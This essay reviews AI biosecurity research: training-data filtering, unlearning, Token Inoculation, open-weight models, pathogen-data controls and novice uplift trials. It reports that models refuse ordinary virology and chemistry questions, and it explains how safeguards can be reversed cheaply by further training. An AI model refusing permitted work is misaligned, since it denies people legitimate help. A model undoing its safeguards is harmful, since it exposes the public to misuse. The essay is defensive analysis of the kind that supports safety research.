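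As a middle course, a company could ask the others about a particular user only after its own investigators had found serious grounds for suspicion. This resembles the proposal that DNA suppliers keep their own records and open them when investigators ask. It would expose far fewer innocent people than a shared list, but it depends on one company noticing enough to ask. It also can't cover someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where there is no account to monitor.

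## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model

An open-weight model comes without the developer's classifiers and reviewers, and users can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. But a model that never learned hazardous material can't explain it, wherever it runs. Leaving that material out of training is the strictest form of ingredient control, because it denies the knowledge to everyone who uses the model, including vaccine developers.

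### Filtering the training material

Data filtering happens before training starts. The developer decides what to exclude, usually by collecting examples of hazardous text and of harmless text on neighbouring subjects. A classifier trained on these examples scores every document in the training data. The developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two. If the filtering worked, the filtered model does much worse on the excluded subject and about as well on everything else.

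Small fragments of text can undermine filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a fragment or remove the entire document.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge they chose medicine, which they tried to remove while keeping the rest of biology. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

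slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to do equally well on the excluded subject

A slowdown of 10 means that, for that subject, nine-tenths of the computing was wasted. In the largest models tested, filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and filtering tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and leading models are far bigger.

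### A test on biology

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on biology closer to the real concern. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their word list removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase, the list alone removed 9.36%. When a classifier rechecked those documents, it classified nearly half as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

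Testing whether the models had lost the knowledge was difficult because always choosing the longest of the four options on the standard test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

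When the team trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded subjects, the filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect good material to be the bigger obstacle, since the collection and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable material and the necessary skills could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing.

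*Deep Ignorance* lists other limits. Its models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the questions tested knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack. Someone else might also find a stronger attack on the models than the team did. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get models that reliably resisted producing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

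A filtered model can still use information it is given, which is the most awkward limit of filtering. When the team gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can search for themselves, so the model would add less in such cases. They also suggest that a developer that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a library restricted to verified users. This would give a vaccine laboratory the missing knowledge without training a second model.

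### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. An algorithm adjusts the weights to scramble the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text, while preserving that activity when it reads harmless text. This costs far less than training a new model, so it would suit a developer that discovers a problem after training.

Safeguards added after a model is trained mostly hide hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, one such method, circuit breaking, did about as well as filtering the training data on ordinary tests. But it quickly became ineffective with further training, even on general text unrelated to biology. A company that further trained such a model on its own paperwork might undo the safeguard by accident.

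Filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning, but estimates of the difference vary. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing token filtering took 13 times as much further training as reversing unlearning, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered documents and found a much bigger advantage over unlearning. The two teams used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, so the general claim is safer than either figure.

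Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it made models worse at using a hazardous passage included in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone, though no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

Another approach keeps the hazardous knowledge in parts of the model that a developer can remove, much as Wybitul suggested for verified access. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models of up to 5 billion weights this way in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. In one, separate modules learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, while the core learned everything else. With a module removed, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data, and it relearned the subject less easily than a model did after unlearning. One training run could also replace five. However,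 Roland and colleagues tested only whether someone with limited data could recover the knowledge, and they expect that a better-equipped person could recover part of it, as with filtering.

### Why hazardous and useful biology are hard to separate

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as hazardous. This is difficult in biology because hazardous and useful knowledge are entangled, sharing terms, methods and causes. A scientist trying to stop an infection and someone trying to start one both need to understand how it spreads. Even a single word can mislead a filter. Rathi and Radford note that "virus" may be a term from virology or computer security, depending on the sentence.

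*Mark, Don't Erase* roughly measures the overlap between hazardous and ordinary knowledge in a language model. Lee, Han and Yun, of the Korean company NAVER, compared the model's internal representations of hazardous questions with those of questions from an ordinary virology exam. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the exam questions.

A filter can therefore be too wide or too narrow. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 biology documents in a collection are hazardous. A wide filter removes 30,000 documents, including 495 of the hazardous ones. Only five hazardous documents get through, but the model loses 29,505 harmless ones, many about infection, immunity and medicine. A narrow filter removes 600 documents, including 400 hazardous ones. The model loses only 200 harmless documents but is still trained on 100 hazardous ones.

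Even a narrow filter that made no mistakes might leave in enough information for a model to work out what was removed, just as the two payroll totals revealed Maria's salary.

Some kinds of data are easier to separate. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. When the team removed only some families of virus, performance fell mostly on those families. A filter can use the labels in public databases, which record the organism each protein comes from, whereas a textbook paragraph has no label showing whether it is dangerous. But filtering out viral proteins also hinders medicine, because people who design vaccines need models that work well on them.

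Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $100 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become an obstacle for much bigger ones. The team measured how well models handled viral proteins in general, and cannot yet convert that into a level of danger.

### Marking the material instead of deleting it

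Lee, Han and Yun argue that developers should stop trying to make models ignorant. Their method, Token Inoculation, published in July 2026, instead attaches warnings to the hazardous training material. A program scores each sentence in a collection of hazardous biology and puts a special marker before those that score above a threshold, about 40% of the total. The model trains on the marked text, then learns in a second stage to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never supplies the marker in ordinary use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

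The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training and with unlearning, using a model with 14 billion weights. The table shows the results when models had to write their own answers.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Ordinary virology questions refused | Ordinary virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 42.7% | 0% | 34.3% |
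| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 5.3% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning | 0.4% | 8.4% | 0% | 24.7% |

Token Inoculation preserved more of the model's useful virology knowledge than the other methods did, but the model still refused a lot of ordinary exam questions (30%). The share of correct answers fell by only about 5 percentage points, so the model would presumably have got most of the refused questions wrong anyway, but a student would still find the refusals annoying. Ordinary refusal training blocked more of the hazardous questions, so a developer that cared only about safety might prefer it.

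The unlearned model rarely refused and usually gave a wrong answer instead. But 13.8% of its replies to hazardous questions still contained practical detail that could help someone do harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45% for the original model. A low score for correct answers can therefore make unlearning look safer than it is.

Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more precisely when it has knowledge of the topics it should refuse. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the second stage of training from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones, though the relationship was only moderate.

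Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the ones that had learned hardly any medicine because of token filtering refused those questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may detect that the subject is unfamiliar but still be unable to separate the dangerous questions within it from the harmless ones, and Lee and colleagues sought that finer distinction.

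Token Inoculation also assumes that the company keeps the weights to itself and controls the marker. Users who typed the marker into a question gained nothing, and refusals rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so a thief would get more from this model than from a filtered one. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the method works against someone who has the weights, and they say that an open-weight model would need other defences as well.

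### Models that anyone can download

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company tried to make its own open-weight model dangerous by training a copy to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats. That copy still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level of capability. This was a sensible test to run before an irreversible release, but it covered one model, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

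Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September. The gap varies by subject, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity. None of these figures is for biology.

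If the general figure is a fair guide, anyone can now download a model about as capable as the best closed models of early September. Anthropic had restricted almost all of biology on Fable 5 three months before that. A filter on a closed model may therefore delay a determined user by only a few months, unless the available open-weight models are weaker in biology than their general scores suggest. Refusals may not hold users back much either, since the least cautious model in the BioTIER tests was open-weight. Methamphetamine buyers similarly turned to Mexican supplies when American ones became scarce.

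Data filtering could change this, because an open-weight model can match the leading models in most subjects while knowing little about one. But every developer of a capable open-weight model would have to filter its data, since people would otherwise download an unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. Practice still varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

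Governments could try to stop the releases instead. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which supports open models. Mozilla points to uses that would work badly through a company's servers, such as diagnosing cassava disease on an East African farmer's phone when it has no signal. Chinese companies might not have followed an American ban. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised to publish its full weights within ten days, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

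### Published research and controls on new data

Anyone who wants to restore the knowledge a filter removed, or give a filtered model that knowledge to read, needs suitable material, and some of it is in the open scientific literature. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such material in 52,713 papers posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 before peer review. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,361. An AI model then scored the 1,000 most recent, based on their titles and abstracts, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 signs of possible misuse. Of these, 232 papers averaged at least 3 on one or more signs.

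If the same proportion held for all 2,361, about 550 papers would qualify, or 1% of the total. Many had clear public health aims. Only 13 of the 1,000 scored highly in all three of the study's groups of signs, which covered risky kinds of research, pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and sensitive technical detail.

The count depends heavily on which AI model scores the papers. A second model gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 from the first. The first model's repeated scores also didn't meet the usual standard of reliability on any of the 17 signs. No large group of experts checked the results. The keyword search would have missed papers that used different wording, and abstracts leave out the methods, where most of the practical detail is. Sharma and colleagues say they mapped the available information. They did not measure whether anyone could use it to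 cause harm, or how much the need for laboratory skills, regulation and safety rules would hinder them.

They suggest that authors could declare possible misuse when they submit a paper, and that journals could keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to researchers who prove their identity. They also hope developers will use this kind of screening to choose what to leave out of training. But because the two judges disagreed so much, what a filter removed could depend largely on which model did the screening.

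*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting earlier, by sorting the data that laboratories produce into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The middle levels cover data that could teach a model how viruses behave in animals and people, and the highest covers data on changes that make a virus more dangerous than its natural form. Researchers would have to prove their identity to use data at the third level or above, and get their planned use approved at the fourth and fifth.

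At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already use such a system for patient records. For the lower restricted levels, one proposal is to limit how much data each person can download in a given period. Few studies require bulk downloads, so this cap would hinder theft more than research. That makes it easier to justify than a cap on how many questions someone may ask an AI model.

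Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules for the United States. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees, which the American policy on DNA screening does not do. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that doctors and researchers could share data quickly.

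The proposal covers only data that laboratories have yet to produce, because restricting data that people have already copied would achieve little. New measurements are a better target than textbook knowledge because they take money and expertise to produce, and at first only the laboratory that made them has them. The findings of Maiwald and colleagues somewhat support the idea, since their models became good at working with a particular family of viruses only after training on data from that family. But they also note that most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do will add dangerous abilities that sequences alone would not. Some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

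## How much AI help adds: experiments with novices

Withholding an answer can prevent harm only if the person who wanted it does worse without it. Suppose 100 beginners each try to repair an antique clock, and six succeed using videos, manuals and a search engine. If six also succeed when they can ask an AI model, blocking access to the model prevents no repairs. If 20 succeed with the model, blocking it prevents up to 14 repairs. But if 18 would have succeeded with another company's model, blocking only the first model prevents just two.

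Researchers measure uplift against the counterfactual, which is the outcome without the AI's help. What to include in the counterfactual depends on who is deciding. A government that could restrict every model should compare AI with the internet and textbooks, while a company that can restrict only its own model should also count the other models its users could turn to. The two biggest studies of biology novices compare AI with the internet alone, so they measure the combined effect of several companies' models, which is usually larger than the effect one company's filter would prevent.

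Clock repair also takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text. A manual can list the steps, but the repairer has to feel when a screw is tight enough and hear when the tick is uneven. Laboratory workers similarly learn to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, often from a colleague standing next to them. If beginners mainly lack this kind of skill, a model that produces text may help them little, however much biology its answers cover.

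### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only access from one task to the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI could use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare their answers.

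AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, or roughly three and a half times the original. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which means an accuracy between 12% and 27% when starting from 5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

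Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on a test of practical virology problems, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores. The comparison may slightly favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It also depends heavily on the ten people who took the written tests.

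AI didn't help novices on one long virology task. They scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team thinks it removed most of AI's advantage by giving everyone the published paper on which the task was based, because finding the right paper was a large part of the problem. The evidence is weak, because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help. But it fits the Nth Country Experiment, where the American government still withholds the physicists' reading list. Much of an AI model's help may come from identifying which of many public documents matter.

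The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, but novices using them scored only 25.3%. Some participants presumably asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices were also overconfident, with or without AI. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

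### What the study found about safeguards

Of the participants with AI, 89.6% did not mention trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use of AI in biology, which goes further than the evidence. Participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, and they were answering test questions, not pursuing a harmful project. Some also had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

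The participants could also switch between companies, and a strict model does little to slow down people who can use a more permissive one. Claude Opus 4, one of the models on offer, refuses many questions of this kind. In its own testing, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and the later GPT-5.4 each refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the same tests. But only 11% of the participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

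The models date from the first half of 2025, before Anthropic put its broad filter on Fable 5 and before Google's filter made Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter. The 89.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards in use now.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer might hinder an attacker more than a refusal would, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That may be true, but wrong answers would mislead honest users too, and would give everyone good reason to distrust the models' correct answers.

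### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Many people expected such a model to help beginners greatly with lab work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this in a trial that its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind.

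*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ only in their access to AI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

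Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

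Almost nobody finished all three core tasks, and AI made no clear difference. The table compares the results with the assumptions the organisers used to decide how many participants they needed, and with forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events).

| Share completing all three core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
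| Average forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which would mean that AI made success about a fifth less likely. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. There were only nine successes in total, so two or three more in either group would have changed the ratio substantially. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

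Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

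After seeing the results, the team combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the count of nine successes does, but it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. The trial's results are consistent with a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for average beginners using those models.

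The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why the models helped so little. Adding them could have slowed some of these novices down, but it would probably have stopped very few from finishing, because few finished even without them.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. One might expect the Forum to prefer a small effect and Sentinel Bio a large one. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design, and the team registered its main outcome before the participants started.

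### Why the bench and the screen disagree

A wrong answer loses a mark in a computer-based test but can waste days in a laboratory, where a beginner may not realise for some time that anything has gone wrong. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, and expert users can spot a bad reply or ask a better question. Hong and colleagues think novices often lack the knowledge to do either. Their participants sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than lighter ones. Confidence in the models fell among participants who had access to them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

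A long project also fails if any one step fails. Suppose repairing the clock takes ten steps, and a beginner manages each of nine steps 95% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. The chance of finishing is about 6%. A model that raises success on each of the nine easier steps to 99% raises the chance of finishing only to 9%, while one that instead raises success on the hard step to 30% raises it to 19%. A person can therefore get real help at most stages and still almost never finish, which is roughly what happened in the trial.

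Tacit knowledge probably explains part of the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in writing. But other results from the trial weaken the usual explanation that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The models did much worse on the DNA task, where they often gave wrong details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. These were errors in facts and reasoning, which a better model can correct without teaching anyone manual skills.

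The novices may also have got less out of the models than others could. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. METR adds that other companies can take months after a model comes out to build tools that make it more useful, so a short trial will miss their effect.

### What the experiments can show about an attacker

The computer study measured whether people could find and recognise correct information about biology, not whether they could use it. The laboratory trial came closer to testing that, but it gave participants things an attacker would have to obtain, including a working laboratory, its supplies and DNA that no supplier had to screen. It also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. So even the participants who completed the core tasks did not show that they could have done such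 work on their own.

In other ways the trial was harder than real life. The participants could not study at home, ask a friend or continue after eight weeks. A strongly motivated person might persist for years, recruit a trained partner or practise until the difficult step became routine. No ethics board would let researchers recruit people who intended harm, so researchers have to infer what such people could do from how paid volunteers perform. A trial of 153 people also mostly measures average performance, but the danger may come from one unusually able person in many thousands.

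Uplift among novices raises the overall danger by a smaller factor, because accidents, experts and governments also contribute to that danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. For example, the danger would double if novices accounted for a quarter of it, their part grew fivefold, and AI did nothing for anyone else (0.75 + 1.25 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently.

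Experts have less to learn from a model than novices do, but they can do more with what they learn, and there is little public evidence on how much AI helps them. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the marks on a planning exercise with AI, compared with 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, because these studies are much harder to run. Skilled volunteers are scarce, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight.

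### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence then available and found little to support the popular fears. In an early study, small groups of students used language models to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. The study concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show that the students would have learned less from a search engine. Two later studies, by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and by OpenAI with 100, compared AI with the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but had not fully published its methods.

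Peppin and colleagues argue more broadly that an attacker needs not only information but also materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release whatever they make, and that help with the reading provides none of these. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. It recommends studying all of these requirements and concentrating safeguards on models built or trained specially for biology, since most general models add little.

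Several authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI models and would benefit from lighter rules. Others did not, including Stephen Casper, who later helped lead the *Deep Ignorance* work on filtering training data. The paper also warns that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible. Its authors thought the harm was still in the future and wanted better evidence before governments based policy on the risk.

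The argument about the chain has held up well, and the laboratory trial supports it. The reading of the earlier experiments is weaker, because a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. Even Active Site's much larger trial could have missed one. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples but still conclude that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk.

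The number of skilled people shows how high the barrier is, but also how much a small uplift could matter if it reached enough people. Suppose that ten million people have some scientific training but lack the required skills. If AI brought one in 1,000 of them up to the necessary level, it would add 10,000 people to the 30,000, an increase of a third. Hardly anyone in either group would want to hurt people.

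### The models have improved since

Most of the sceptics' evidence concerned GPT-4 and models of its generation. The on-screen study used models about two years newer than GPT-4 and found a large gain, but it tested different tasks, so the newer models may not explain all of the difference. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

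SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026 with its biological filters switched off. The model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also did well at longer tasks it had to carry out on its own, such as reproducing published AI tools for biology. This matters more for uplift than the benchmark scores do. Beginners who use a model badly lose much of its ability, and when the model can do the computer work itself, the result depends less on their skill.

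OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability for biological and chemical risk, but that is a decision about precautions and can't replace a laboratory trial.

Such trials take much longer than the models take to change. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running, according to METR's account by a co-author of the study. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests in between. If a trial showed that a company had underestimated a model, the company could tighten its filters for a model on its own servers, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight model.

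METR also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Classifiers take months to develop, and using them early gives developers time to reduce false positives. This is a sensible reason to build and test a filter early, but a weaker reason to block most biology questions straight away, because people who lose access are worse off whether or not the uplift turns out to be real.

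### From published knowledge to new designs

The comparison with the internet depends on the useful information already being online, as some of it is in the open scientific literature. This is less true when an AI model can produce new designs, because those designs haven't been published anywhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, shows that general-purpose models can now design proteins, the molecules that do most of the work in living cells. The models used reasoning and computer code to design protein structures and sequences, which scientists usually do with AI systems built for biology. In one laboratory experiment, the models had to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs and diagnostic tests work. In another, they had to find new sequences that would fold into given shapes.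 The tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

Anthropic had reported related work in August. Designing a protein binder normally requires knowledge of biology, modelling and a changing set of software tools, as well as days spent running them. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) wrote the working knowledge for such a project into a single set of instructions and tested how much of the expertise and labour Claude could supply. Evidently, a good deal of the knowledge about running these programs that had seemed to come only from practice can be written down, though this may be less true of work done by hand.

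These results weaken one part of the sceptical case. Peppin and colleagues thought AI tools for biology posed a limited danger because they often failed outside simulations and only skilled people could use them well. A general model that can operate the tools, or do some of their work itself, lowers the skill required. But a protein that attaches to its target is still a long way from being a working medicine, and further still from being a weapon. Somebody also has to make the protein, usually from synthetic DNA, so a DNA supplier that screens its orders may still be able to stop a dangerous one.

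For a developer deciding what to restrict, design help differs from explanation because it is harder to get elsewhere. A user who is refused an explanation of a textbook fact can look it up, but one who is refused help with a new design has to find another capable model or a trained designer. Refusing design help may therefore hinder an attacker much more. It also hinders honest researchers more, because protein design is among the most promising uses of AI in medicine.

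### Much less evidence on chemistry

Both of the large experiments with novices tested biology, and their results don't transfer easily to chemistry. Chemists don't have to keep cells alive for weeks, and the materials they need are subject to different controls. AI might therefore help a beginner more in chemistry than in biology, or less, and the experiments give little reason to favour either answer.

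Developers' own tests also focus heavily on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", but none of their names refers to chemistry. Medicinal chemistry appears elsewhere in the document, among the tests of what the model can do for legitimate research. The multiple-choice test on which Gemini and DeepSeek models beat human chemists did not measure uplift either.

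OpenAI and Anthropic restrict chemistry along with biology, which may be reasonable when a mistake could be very harmful. But for now, a chemist whose question a model refuses is held back by a precaution based mostly on evidence about biology.
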